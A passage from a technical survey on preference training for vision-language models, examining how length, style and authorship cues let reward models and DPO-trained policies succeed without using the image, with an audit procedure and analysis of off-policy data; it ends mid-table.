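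Some evidence comes from policies trained by reinforcement learning instead. In *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), training with a caption beside each image improved a model's score on a visual grounding task by about 4 points over the untrained model, while training on the images without captions improved it by about 14. Unlike a stylistic cue, a caption contains real information about the picture, so the comparison shows only that an easier source of information in the text can hold back visual learning.

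Li and colleagues tested how their reward models affect the answers a user would get. InternVL2-8B wrote 64 answers to each question, the reward model picked one, and GPT-4o graded it. On LLaVA-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, the average grade was 73.3 without selection. Selecting with the VLFeedback reward model raised it to 80.5, while selecting with the POVID one lowered it to 69.6. On MMHal-V, which grades hallucination, the POVID model raised the score slightly, from 3.26 to 3.43, so it had learned something useful about hallucination despite the shortcut.

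### Newer datasets and benchmarks

The chosen answer looks much harder to predict in RLAIF-V. Li, Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open vision-language model, on 15,000 pairs from the dataset. With the images included, the model picked the chosen answer in 63.7% of held-out pairs after full training and 55.1% when they trained only a scoring layer. One model writes both answers in RLAIF-V, which should remove the authorship cue, and the low accuracy suggests that the pairs contain no strong cue that a model this size can find. But noisy labels or errors too subtle for a small model could also explain why accuracy was low even with the images, so these results don't show that the pairs teach a model to look at the image.

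Other recent datasets may be no cleaner than the older ones. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *DT2IT-MRM* that a fixed group of models wrote the answers in MM-RLHF and that the chosen ones often come from the stronger models. In parts of the data for IXC-2.5-Reward, a single model wrote all the rejected answers. In both cases, training could reward the style of the model that wrote an answer. This is an inference from how developers built the data, and a text-only classifier would be the obvious way to test it.

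*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) directly measures how much the image helps on benchmarks that rank judges and reward models. Six vision-language models chose between two answers, with and without the image. On the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with the human choice 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. No judge gained more than 2.9 points from the image on that benchmark, or more than about 4 on VL-RewardBench.

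Those numbers are far below the 85% that Li and colleagues measured, but the two tests measure different things. Zou and colleagues' judges had no training on the benchmark, so their text-only accuracy reflects the preferences they already had. A classifier trained on the benchmark's own pairs could find cues that these judges don't use.

They already preferred informative answers, meaning ones that add explanation and detail. GPT-4o, working without the image, labelled one answer in each pair as the more informative. People preferred the less informative answer in 32% of pairs, so always picking the more informative one would be right about 68% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o was with the image. GPT-4o as a judge was right on 85.3% of pairs where people preferred the more informative answer and on 26.3% of the rest. This 59-point gap shrank to 44.6 points when Zou and colleagues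 kept only pairs of similar length, further evidence that balancing length leaves other cues in place.

Judges make some use of the image. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), judges decided whether to accept single answers, and a blank image made them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and condition. How much they need the image seems to depend on what else is wrong with an answer. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that judges are highly accurate when a bad answer contains both a false visual claim and faulty reasoning, but substantially less accurate when only the visual claim is false.

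Preference pairs can be made hard to separate by text alone. In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) took correct step-by-step answers and changed one visual claim in each, keeping the surrounding text fluent. They tested five open judges on these pairs without the image, across four datasets. None of the 20 accuracies differed reliably from 50%, but the datasets had only 16 to 104 examples, and the highest accuracy was 64%. With the image, one judge, VisualPRM-8B, found the error 85% of the time on average. As in Zou and colleagues' test, the judges had not trained on these pairs, so the text could still contain a cue that a model could learn through training.

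### Auditing a new dataset

Li and colleagues' method can be turned into a check that a developer runs before preference training. It costs a few short training runs.

1. **Train a text-only classifier.** Split the pairs so that no image appears in both training and test data. Then train two copies of the same model to pick the chosen answer, one with images and one without. About 1,200 test pairs are enough to measure an accuracy near 85% to within 2 points. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) makes the case for a similar step with visual benchmarks, to expose shortcuts that need no image.

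2. **Compare it with an untrained judge.** Ask a language model that has never trained on the dataset to pick the better answer from the text. Its accuracy gives a rough idea of how far general plausibility and helpfulness go. If training on the dataset then adds 30 points, most of that increase probably comes from how someone built the pairs.

3. **Match the lengths.** Keep equal numbers of pairs in which the chosen answer is longer and shorter, and do this separately for each type of question. It is worth retraining the classifier on matched data as well as retesting it, because a classifier that learned length first may have missed other cues. If accuracy stays high, the next job is to name the remaining cue. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for such features. On RewardBench2, a text-only benchmark, it found length, formatting, markdown headers and apologetic refusals without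 any instruction to look for them.

4. **Test on a dataset built differently.** Train on the new pairs with and without images, test both models elsewhere, and compute SFD. Accuracy below 50% suggests that a cue has reversed. Shared examples can spoil this test, so it needs a check for duplicates first. Li, Fan and colleagues found that RLAIF-V overlaps with 326 of the 1,247 pairs in VL-RewardBench. Models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V scored 80% on those pairs, against 60–64% for models that had never seen the data, and their lead disappeared on the remaining pairs.

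5. **Swap the images.** Give the image-trained model the right image, a blank one and an image from another pair. The wrong image matters because a model can react to the absence of any picture without using what a picture contains. In Khanbayov and Kurban's tests, four commercial judges changed their verdict in 77% of cases when the image was blank but only 57% when it was the wrong one. Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, ran all three conditions on an untrained judge and found accuracy near chance with either substitute. In some of their examples the answers were themselves images, however, so a low score there says little about text-only cues.

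The developer should interpret the two accuracies from the first step together. If both are high, as with POVID, a model can pick the chosen answer in most pairs from the text alone and has little left to learn from the image. A text-only accuracy near 50% is a good sign only if accuracy with the image is much higher. If both are low, as with the small model on RLAIF-V, the developer should check a sample of labels by hand and repeat the test with a stronger model.

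## What shows that a trained model has learned style instead of visual accuracy?

A text-only classifier can show that a dataset contains a cue, but not that a policy trained on the dataset with DPO has learned it. The sign that the policy has learned it is that reward accuracy rises during training while answers about images don't improve. Both measurements are necessary because reward accuracy is a poor guide to answer quality, even without images. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the reward accuracy of text-only models trained with DPO had little or no correlation with how often their answers won in comparisons with other answers.

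### How much the two answers differ

Wadhawan and colleagues measured how much the paired answers differ in wording in five datasets, including VaPR, their own set of minimal-edit pairs. They used word-level edit distance, the smallest number of word insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one answer into the other. Zhao and colleagues built the HA-DPO dataset by having GPT-4 correct a model's descriptions. In the CSR method, the model writes and scores its own answers.

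| Dataset | Edit distance (words) | Average length gap (tokens) | Pairs in which the rejected answer is longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaPR | 6 | 3 | 79% |
| POVID | 30 | 16 | 76% |
| HA-DPO | 49 | 18 | 59% |
| RLAIF-V | 62 | 15 | 55% |
| CSR | 97 | 27 | 62% |

Wadhawan and colleagues warn that DPO may exploit length and style when the edit distance between chosen and rejected answers is larger, and they apply this warning to RLAIF-V and CSR. But edit distance doesn't measure which answer is plainer, so a dataset gets the same score whether its chosen answers are the plainer ones always or only half the time. Large differences in wording are harmful only if they consistently distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones.

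Among answers of up to 100 tokens, the chosen and rejected answers differ by a similar amount in POVID and RLAIF-V. The edit distance is 16 words in POVID and 17 in RLAIF-V, and the average length gap is 10 tokens in both. But the rejected answer is longer in 90% of these POVID pairs and only 57% of the RLAIF-V pairs. Always picking the shorter answer would therefore work very well on POVID but little better than guessing on RLAIF-V.

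POVID's overall figures obscure this because they combine two groups of answers. Among its long answers, length is barely a cue, since the rejected answer is longer in 54% of pairs. The average across both groups is 76%. Much of the gap in edit distance between POVID and RLAIF-V also arises because RLAIF-V has more long answers, which need more edits.

VaPR has the smallest distance and appears to have the most consistent length cue, but when its rejected answer is longer, the average difference is only one token. Each dataset's percentages add up to 100, so ties aren't counted separately, although swapping one word for another must often produce them. The 79% therefore probably includes many pairs of equal length. If it doesn't, a classifier could use even a one-token difference, because the cue's usefulness depends on how consistent the difference is.

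### Reward accuracy during training

To see how such differences affect DPO, Wadhawan and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on three sets of pairs for the same number of steps. They used 17,000 pairs from POVID, 10,000 from VaPR, and a third set built by applying SIMA to the 10,000 VaPR questions. For each SIMA pair, the model wrote one answer by always taking the most probable token and another by random sampling, then judged which was better.

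Reward accuracy on POVID quickly reached 100%. On VaPR it rose more gradually and never reached 100%. On SIMA it improved slowly and reached only about 50%.

Wadhawan and colleagues explain these curves with a quantity that they measured before training, the reference gap:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}} = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x,m) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x,m)$$

The gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers under the reference model (chosen minus rejected) was larger for POVID than for VaPR. The chosen answers in the two datasets were about equally probable, so POVID's rejected answers must be less probable. Wadhawan and colleagues attribute the larger gap to greater differences in length and style between POVID's chosen and rejected answers, and suggest that the model overfitted to those differences.

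Length can produce a large gap between the reference model's log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected answers. If a rejected answer has 13 extra tokens and the model gives each a probability of 60%, they lower the answer's log-probability by about 6.6 nats. But the model can also give a false statement a low probability because the statement doesn't match the image, so style isn't the only possible cause of a large gap. The gap also doesn't directly raise reward accuracy, because every pair's reward margin is zero at the start of training, whatever the size of its gap.

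The SIMA result has a simpler explanation than the one Wadhawan and colleagues give. Each pair's weight in the DPO gradient starts at 0.5 whatever the reference gap, and the gap doesn't change how moving away from the reference model affects the loss. The near-zero average gap they found therefore doesn't support their argument that the reference model no longer restrains training, so that training amplifies weak signals.

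Part of the low accuracy comes from the 20% of SIMA pairs with two identical answers, which always get identical rewards. If those ties count as misses, the highest possible accuracy is 80%, and a score of 50% means the model ranked 62.5% of the remaining pairs correctly. The labels may account for much of the rest, since the model that wrote the answers also chose between them. Low reward accuracy can therefore come from bad data as well as difficult visual distinctions.

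The other half of the sign is that the model's scores on image benchmarks barely changed. After DPO on POVID, LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores changed by between −0.5 and +0.7 percentage points on five benchmarks: SEED-Bench, CV-Bench, MMStar, POPE and NaturalBench. Scores for Qwen2VL-7B, a stronger model, changed by half a point or less on the same five. NaturalBench is especially relevant because it asks the same question about two similar images with different answers, so a model that ignores the image must get one of them wrong. LLaVA's score on it rose from 12.7 to 13.2.

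LLaVA did improve by 2.4 points on LLaVA-in-the-Wild, where GPT-4 grades free-form answers and style can influence the grade. A style shortcut would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak because even the VaPR-trained model changed by no more than 1.4 points on the five image benchmarks.

### A shortcut, or only easy pairs?

Reward accuracy can also rise quickly because the visual errors are obvious. If a rejected caption adds an elephant to a photograph of a kitchen, a model can learn to reject it using the image.

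Qiu, Ning and colleagues favour this kind of explanation in *DA-DPO*. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the dataset from Pi and colleagues, held back 10% of the pairs, and sorted these into four groups from easiest to hardest. Throughout training, rewards stayed higher for the easy pairs than for the hard ones, which they take as evidence that DPO overfits to easy pairs.

Qiu and colleagues use the reference gap as one measure of difficulty and call a pair easy if the gap is large, whereas Wadhawan and colleagues take a large gap as evidence of stylistic difference. A pair can be easy because of its style, so the size of the gap doesn't distinguish between these interpretations.

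Another of their measures comes closer to separating style from visual accuracy. It uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, and counts a pair as easy if the chosen answer scores much higher than the rejected one. Rewards were higher for these easy pairs too. Some of the fast learning may therefore come from visible errors, though a stylistic difference could also affect CLIP's scores.

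A model can reach high accuracy even when length and authorship don't distinguish the two answers. Li, Fan and colleagues trained a small scoring layer to prefer a human caption to a copy with some colours, numbers, sizes or spatial words changed, which kept the author and length the same. The layer picked the original in 82.0% of held-out pairs with one changed word, 97.3% with three, and 99.6% with every such word changed, about 14 per caption. Its accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench was almost the same, at 67.3%, 67.3% and 68.1%, so it was hardly any better at judging other answers even though the training task had become much easier.

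Li, Fan and colleagues also trained a model to reject captions that belonged to a different image. It reached 99% on its training task but scored 55.9% on the benchmark, slightly below the untrained model's 56.3%. They attribute this to a shortcut based on length and style. Accuracy near 100% therefore occurred both with a suspected shortcut and with pairs that differed only in facts. The factual edits are not a perfect control, since 14 random substitutions can make a caption sound odd even without the image. These were also reward models, so the experiment shows only that accuracy near 100% is ambiguous, not what happened in the DPO run on POVID.

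A text-only test is more informative than the speed of learning. A reward model without images was right on 99.5% of POVID's pairs, so the wording is enough to explain the rapid rise in DPO's reward accuracy. The policy could still have used the images. A developer could check this by giving both the policy and the reference model the wrong image for each pair and recomputing the implicit rewards. If reward accuracy stayed near 100%, the policy would be relying on the wording.

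In related evidence, *mDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found that a 3-billion-parameter model scored about the same on a hallucination benchmark whether or not its DPO training included images. The result does not identify which cue the model used.

### When a medical model copies the reference style

*Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence, having tracked style, reward accuracy and correctness together. Asking doctors to compare answers is expensive, so developers of medical models often use the dataset's reference answer as the chosen one and the model's own answer as the rejected one. The references tend to be short and structured, while the models write longer explanations. The two answers in every pair can therefore differ in style, whether or not the model's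 answer contains a medical mistake.

After DPO on such pairs, the model's answers became about as short as the references. Reward accuracy rose, but medical accuracy did not. The model had learned the preferred style without getting better at reading the images. When Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues instead made pairs by editing the model's own answers, its style changed less.

A separate experiment compared ways of writing the preference pairs while keeping the training loss the same. The base model was HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical vision-language model. SLAKE and VQA-RAD are sets of questions about medical images. Closed questions have a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no, and open questions take a free-form answer. GPT-4o-mini compared each response with the correct answer.

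| Training pairs | SLAKE, closed | SLAKE, open | VQA-RAD, closed | VQA-RAD, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 70.3% | 47.5% | 68.6% | 40.5% |
| Reference chosen over the model's own answer | 73.6% | 47.8% | 70.9% | 38.9% |
| Both answers in the style of the reference | 80.8% | 52.4% | 73.6% | 44.2% |

The pairs with mismatched styles produced small gains on closed questions and almost none on open ones. Weighted by the frequency of each question type, the overall gain was about 1.3 points on SLAKE and 0.7 on VQA-RAD. When both answers imitated the reference, the gains were about 6.8 points on SLAKE and 4.4 on VQA-RAD.

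This comparison helps to separate two problems with reference answers: they differ in style from the rejected answers, and the model would rarely have written them itself. In the last row of the table, both answers have the unfamiliar style, yet training worked much better. The style difference within each pair therefore seems to have harmed training more than the unfamiliar style did.

The two sets of pairs may also have differed in how often they included a medical error. The base model answers roughly half of the questions correctly. If the mismatched set included such questions, both answers in many of its pairs were medically right, and the model could learn only style from them. The pairs with matched styles always contained a medical error. Part of their advantage may therefore come from these errors, in addition to the lack of a style difference.

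Two examples from the DPO-trained model show how far its style could change. Asked whether a chest X-ray showed lung consolidation, the base model wrongly described it in both lungs, while the DPO model correctly answered "No". Asked whether the costophrenic angles, where the diaphragm meets the ribs, were preserved, the base model correctly said yes and explained why, but the DPO model wrongly answered "No" again. A reader can't tell from one-word answers like these whether the model used the image. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues selected these cases, so the examples don't show how often DPO corrected or introduced an error.

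### Which words receive the reward

The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so researchers can check whether training has changed the rewards for the medical words or for the phrasing around them. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues did this with chest X-ray reports. They had three trained models score the same reports and recorded which one gave the medical words the highest total reward. The first was trained with ordinary DPO, and the second with MMedPO, a variant that gives more weight to clinically important pairs. The third was trained with their own method, which rewards only the phrases that decide correctness.

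If the three models were equally likely to win, each would come first in 33.3% of reports. On correct reports, DPO came first for medical words in 14.0% of cases and for all other words in 36.2%. On reports with medical errors, the winner was the model that gave the wrong medical words the lowest reward, and DPO won only 16.5% of the time.

DPO put more reward on medical words than both other models only 14.0% of the time. That figure is not the share of DPO's reward that went to medical words. One of the other models was trained specifically to reward such phrases and ranked first 59.0% of the time, which left few cases where DPO could. MMedPO, which ranked first 27.0% of the time, is a fairer comparison because it also scores whole answers. The test is still useful because it measures the trained policy directly and needs no judge.

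Attention is a less reliable sign. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues measured how much of the model's attention fell on the part of the image relevant to the question. In the later layers, DPO-trained models were no better than the base models at keeping their attention there, which suggests that DPO had not improved their use of the image. But Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* that models often attend to the right place and still answer wrongly. In one example, a model misread the number on a bus while its attention was concentrated on that number.

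### Checking whether the answers improved

A model can improve on one benchmark and get worse on another, so results from only one can give a misleading picture of what it has learned. In tests by Zou, Deng and colleagues, ordinary DPO lowered LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate on AMBER from 40.4% to 34.5% and raised its coverage from 50.1% to 55.5%. On MMHal-Bench, which uses questions instead of image descriptions, the same training raised the hallucination rate from 59.2% to 65.8%.

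Even a real improvement may have little to do with the preference labels. Li, Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B with DPO on pairs of its own answers, choosing the "better" answer in each pair at random. The share of its image captions with a hallucinated object fell from 44.6% to 41.2%. Labels from automatic correctness checks did no better on this measure, lowering the share to 41.4%.

The checked labels did show a benefit on a finer measure, the share of all object mentions that were hallucinated. It fell from 8.3% to 7.3% with the checked labels, but only to 8.2% with the random ones. The test used 500 captions, so each drop in the first measure amounts to about 16 or 17 captions and could be partly chance. The set with checked labels was also larger, with 3,462 pairs against 1,999. Even so, a control run with random labels takes little effort, and without one a developer could easily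 credit the labels with an improvement they did not cause.

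## Why does it matter which model wrote the answers?

When another model writes the answers in a preference pair, training can suffer in two ways. If the chosen and rejected answers have different authors, the policy can tell them apart by recognising the author, so authorship becomes a text-only cue. If the policy would rarely write either answer itself, it may learn little from the pair, even when the wording doesn't reveal which answer was chosen. The two problems often occur together, but each can occur alone.

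| Author of chosen answer | Author of rejected answer | Is authorship a cue? | Which answers are off-policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy | The policy | No | Neither |
| A stronger model | The policy | Yes | The chosen one |
| A stronger model | A weaker third model | Yes | Both |
| Another model | The same other model | No | Both |

Authorship cues and off-policy answers need different remedies. A developer can weaken an authorship cue by mixing many authors into both the chosen and the rejected answers, but this does not make the answers more probable under the policy.

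### Authorship as a cue

The Bradley-Terry loss used to train reward models can also train an authorship detector. *InterPol* (2026) uses it to train one for LM Arena, a site where people vote between answers from anonymous models. Each training pair contains one answer from a target model and one from a different model, and the detector learns to score the target's answer higher. For each question, the method picks the competing answer that is closest in meaning, so that differences in content help the detector less. A preference dataset in which GPT-4o writes every chosen answer and the policy writes every rejected one has the same structure, so a reward model trained on it could unintentionally become an authorship detector.

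In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how such pairs affect the safety of text-only models. They gave six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters supervised training that included safety data, and built preference pairs from 10,000 safety-related prompts in several ways. In one version, the policy wrote several answers, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. In others, the policy wrote only the rejected answer, and the chosen one came from GPT-4o, a larger open model or the human-preferred answers in the original dataset. In two more, a reward model picked both answers from those written by 6 or 11 models. After DPO, Wang and colleagues gave each model 100 harmful requests and counted the responses that GPT-4o rated as most harmful.

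Models trained on their own answers were the safest, followed by those trained on answers from a pool of models. Models trained on pairs in which the preferred answer always came from another model were the least safe.

The training curves suggest why it matters which model wrote the answers. When GPT-4o wrote one answer in each pair and the policy wrote the other, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. A linear classifier could separate chosen from rejected answers almost perfectly, scoring chosen ones near 1 and rejected ones near 0. When the policy wrote both answers, the loss fell slowly and the classifier's scores overlapped. Across all the models and datasets, the safest policies came from pairs that were moderately easy to separate. Wang and colleagues suggest that if pairs are very hard to separate, the safety signal may be too weak or the labels inconsistent.

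They also tried to identify the cue, using pairs that compared human-preferred answers with the policy's own. Attacks succeeded 51% of the time after training on these pairs. The rate was 49% when they matched average lengths, 60% when they removed formatting marks, and 53% when they matched the answers' relevance to the prompt. With only 100 test requests, all of these differences could be due to chance, so no single control clearly helped.

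A stylistic shortcut may not fully explain why attacks succeed more often. If the label depends only on which model wrote the answer, even the policy's safe refusals count as rejected answers, and DPO makes them less likely. That could help attacks succeed even if the policy had learned nothing about style. The self-written pairs avoid this problem because a reward model judged both answers.

Wang and colleagues describe the harm as specific to safety, since average scores on five general benchmarks hardly depended on which model wrote the pairs. But averages can hide changes in opposite directions. Mistral-7B-v0.3 averaged 50% across the five benchmarks whether it learned from GPT-4o's answers or its own. With GPT-4o's answers, it scored 50% on TruthfulQA and 37% on MMLU, compared with 39% and 43% with its own.

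Curci and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the harm goes beyond safety. When one fixed pair of models wrote the answers, their 1-billion-parameter model lost 0.3 points on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and gained 0.5 on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. With the original data, which came from many models, it gained 7.8 points on IFEval and 6.3 on GSM8K.

They explain the benefit of mixing authors with an extension of their formula for the strength of a cue. In the simplest case, authors A and B each write one answer in every pair. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the shares of their answers that have some feature, and let $q$ be the share of pairs in which A's answer is the chosen one. If the choice between the answers doesn't depend on the feature itself, a guess based on the feature is right with probability

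$$\mathrm{Acc}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert 2q-1 \rvert\,\lvert p_A - p_B \rvert$$

Suppose model A uses bullet points in 90% of its answers and model B in 30%. If A's answer is always the chosen one, picking the answer with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither have them, finds the chosen answer 80% of the time. If A's answer is chosen in only 60% of pairs, accuracy drops to 56%.

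In practice the balance is rarely even, because better models win more often. *Style over Substance* (2026) examines human preferences between descriptions of emotion. A classifier given only who wrote each description scored 65.5, where guessing scores about 50, while one given only the lengths scored 56.1. Trained judges had learned the same pattern. When people preferred the description from the author who usually loses, the judges still chose the usual winner's 63–80% of the time.

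Having different models write the two answers is not always harmful. For text-only reasoning, *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports that a wider capability gap between the two models steadily improved results outside the training domain. One possible reason is that a stronger model's habits, such as checking a calculation, are part of what makes its reasoning correct, so a policy benefits from imitating them. Imitating a stronger model's prose style, however, is little help in deciding whether a photograph contains a dog.

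### The argument that off-policy answers cannot be learned

Yang and colleagues argue that DPO cannot teach a model an answer that it would almost never write. Their argument starts from the goal that DPO shares with older reinforcement-learning methods:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,m,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}[P\,\|\,Q] = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

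The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. If the policy gives an answer some positive probability while the reference model's probability for it approaches zero, the ratio inside the logarithm grows without limit, and so does the penalty. Yang and colleagues conclude that the policy can only produce answers within the reference model's support, the set of answers with nonzero probability. On this view, DPO can never teach the policy a strictly off-policy chosen answer.

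They also explain what happens during training. A pair's weight in the gradient starts at 0.5, so the first update raises the probability of the improbable chosen answer. But that update also makes the answer's implicit reward very large, which pushes the pair's weight towards zero. Training on the pair then practically stops before the answer becomes probable enough for the model to write.

### How far the argument holds

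A language model turns its scores for possible next tokens into probabilities with a function called softmax, which gives every token a probability above zero. Every possible answer therefore lies within the reference model's support, and "never" is true only in the limit. For a real answer, what matters is the size of the penalty. If the reference model gives an answer probability $p$ and the policy gives it probability $q$, the KL divergence must be at least

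$$q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

If the reference model gives each token in a 100-token answer a probability of 80%, the divergence must be at least 0.17 nats for the policy to write that exact answer 1% of the time. If each token has a probability of 10%, the minimum is about 2.2 nats. The second answer is roughly $10^{90}$ times less probable than the first under the reference model, but the minimum divergence is only about 13 times as large.

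Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from a problem with a KL penalty, but the DPO loss has no such term. The loss depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of the two answers. For a single pair, it keeps falling as that difference grows, however far the policy has moved from the reference model.

*P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that as the reference probability of the chosen answer goes to zero, the answer's implicit reward becomes infinite and the pair's weight in the gradient goes to zero. This holds only if the policy's probability stays fixed while the reference model's shrinks. But the two probabilities are equal at the start of training, so the reward is 0 and the weight is 0.5, however small they are.

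Yang and colleagues avoid this mistake, and their version identifies a real weakness of DPO, which is that an answer's implicit reward can become large while the answer remains very improbable. Suppose training raises a chosen answer's probability from $10^{-40}$ to $10^{-20}$ and leaves the rejected answer's unchanged. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the margin is 4.6 and the pair's weight has dropped to 0.01, but the model will still almost never write the chosen answer.

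A policy can learn from an answer without learning to reproduce it word for word. If an annotator corrects three words in a 60-word description, the policy may already assign high probability to most of the other words. Training helps if it makes the corrected words more likely for similar pictures, even if that exact description remains very rare.

An authorship cue can also drive the weight toward zero by letting the margin grow quickly. Either problem could therefore explain the near-zero loss that Wang and colleagues saw with GPT-4o's answers.

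### What the KL measurements show

Yang and colleagues tested their argument by comparing DPO alone with their own method, which first fine-tunes the model on corrected answers to make them more probable, then applies DPO. They measured how far each trained policy's next-token probabilities had moved along 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily revised, and averaged over the tokens.

| Model measured | Compared with | Average KL, 7B model | Average KL, 13B model |
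|---|---|---|---|
| After DPO alone | Base model | 0.039 | 0.044 |
| After fine-tuning and DPO | Base model | 0.371 | 0.261 |
| After fine-tuning alone | Base model | 0.276 | 0.174 |
| After fine-tuning and DPO | Fine-tuned model | 0.025 | 0.036 |

In the 7-billion-parameter model, the full method moved the policy almost ten times as far from the base model as DPO alone did. The full method also made the revised answers clearly more probable, while DPO alone barely changed their probability. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that DPO cannot reach off-policy answers by itself.

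Most of the movement, however, came from the supervised fine-tuning. DPO then moved the 7-billion-parameter model by 0.025, less than the 0.039 it moved the model without prior fine-tuning, and the larger model shows the same pattern. So making the answers more probable beforehand did not make DPO change the policy more. The peak learning rate was 20 times higher for fine-tuning than for DPO, which may explain much of the difference between the two stages.

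A model can learn a lot even when the KL divergence is small. Without the fine-tuning step, training still lowered the smaller model's hallucination rate on AMBER from 34.7% to 22.6%, and with the step, the rate fell to 11.6%. Coverage was almost the same in both cases, at 48.0% and 47.9%, so the extra reduction did not come from mentioning fewer of the listed objects.

The fine-tuning step clearly helped, but DPO also worked without it. This could still be consistent with the support argument. The model had written the rejected answers itself, so it may have learned mainly to avoid its own mistakes and learned little from the corrected answers.

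### A proof about a single token

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, make two observations about why off-policy training should fail. The first is that DPO reweights the reference model:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto f_x\big(r(x,y)\big)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ stands for the question and image together, $\pi_r$ is the best policy for reward $r$, and $f_x$ is a weight that never falls as the reward rises. Yu and colleagues assume that this weight has an upper bound, so an answer's probability stays near zero if its reference probability is near zero. Their argument is close to the support argument and has the same limitation, because a bounded weight can still be enormous. In DPO, the weight is $\exp(r/\beta)$. When $\beta$ is 0.1, a reward 2 higher than every other answer's multiplies an answer's odds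 by about 485 million, which raises a reference probability of one in a billion to about 33%.

Their other observation is that a hallucination that dominates before off-policy training still dominates afterwards. They consider the model's choice of one next token. Let $h$ be the most probable token, which is wrong, let $z$ be the token that the training example teaches, and let $c$ be any other token that would not be a hallucination. Write $d_c(t)$ for the lead of $h$ over $c$ after $t$ gradient steps, meaning the probability of $h$ minus that of $c$. Their Remark 4.1 states that one more step cannot shrink this lead:

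$$d_c(t+1) \;\ge\; d_c(t) \;\ge\; 0 \qquad \text{for every } c \neq z$$

The condition $c \neq z$ excludes the correct token, which training is supposed to make most probable. The remark compares the hallucinated token only with tokens that the example doesn't train the model to produce, so the correct token could still become more probable than the hallucinated one.

A small calculation with the proof's update rule shows this happening. In the example, a picture shows two dogs and the model must choose the next word after "The picture shows". Training teaches "two", but the model gives "three" the highest probability. Its only other option is "some", which is vague but true. The proof's step size, which is the learning rate times the squared length of the model's feature vector, is set to 0.5 here.

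| | "two" (taught) | "three" (wrong) | "some" (true, not taught) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| After 1 step | 16% | 53% | 31% |
| After 4 steps | 47% | 30% | 23% |

"Three" stays ahead of "some" throughout, but "two" overtakes both. The lead of "three" over "some" also shrinks, from 30 points to 22 after one step and 7 after four, although according to the remark it cannot. The remark's mistake comes from a sign error in the last line of the proof, since the lines before it imply that the lead cannot grow. It is still true that "three" stays ahead of "some" for small enough steps.

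The proof also describes a much simpler kind of training than DPO. It uses ordinary cross-entropy on one correct token, with no rejected answer, and assumes that training repeats a single context and changes only the model's final layer. It uses the fact that the answer is off-policy only to assume that the taught token isn't already the model's most likely token. In DPO, the rejected answer can contain a wrong token that the policy generated, and the loss then directly lowers that token's probability. The proof therefore doesn't show that off-policy preference pairs leave a model's main hallucinations in place.

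### Changing one thing at a time

An experiment by Yu and colleagues gives better evidence. They built pairs from the policy's own samples, then made a second version by replacing each chosen answer with the dataset's reference answer. After DPO, the response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 13.7% with the policy's own answers and 24.3% with the reference answers. The rate had been 48.7% after the previous round of training, so even training on the second version halved it.

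However, the replacement made the chosen answers less probable under the policy and also gave the chosen and rejected answers different authors. The main comparison by Wang and colleagues has the same ambiguity, because GPT-4o's answers are both off-policy and easy to recognise.

Curci and colleagues come closer to isolating the authorship cue. They trained six further models, from the Qwen, Gemma, Aya and Mistral families, on a dataset designed for a different model. All six improved on average with the original, judge-ranked data. When Qwen3-4B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one, three got worse, and the other three stayed about the same or improved much less. Other models wrote most of the answers in both versions, so low probability under the policy is unlikely to explain the difference, though the judge may explain part of it. The gains with the original data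 suggest that a model can learn a good deal from answers it did not write when authorship doesn't reveal which answer was chosen.

An ablation by Nam and Jeong isolates the off-policy problem more cleanly than any of these comparisons. In their ViPSy method, LLaVA-1.5-7B writes eight descriptions of an image using a list of visible objects, and a judge picks the best and the worst. For the ablation, they made the lists the same way but had another model write all eight descriptions. In both versions, the same model writes both answers in a pair, so authorship does not indicate which one is chosen.

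| Author of both answers | Average hallucination | Object HalBench, response level | AMBER hallucination rate | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.24 | 51.3% | 36.8% | 39.53 |
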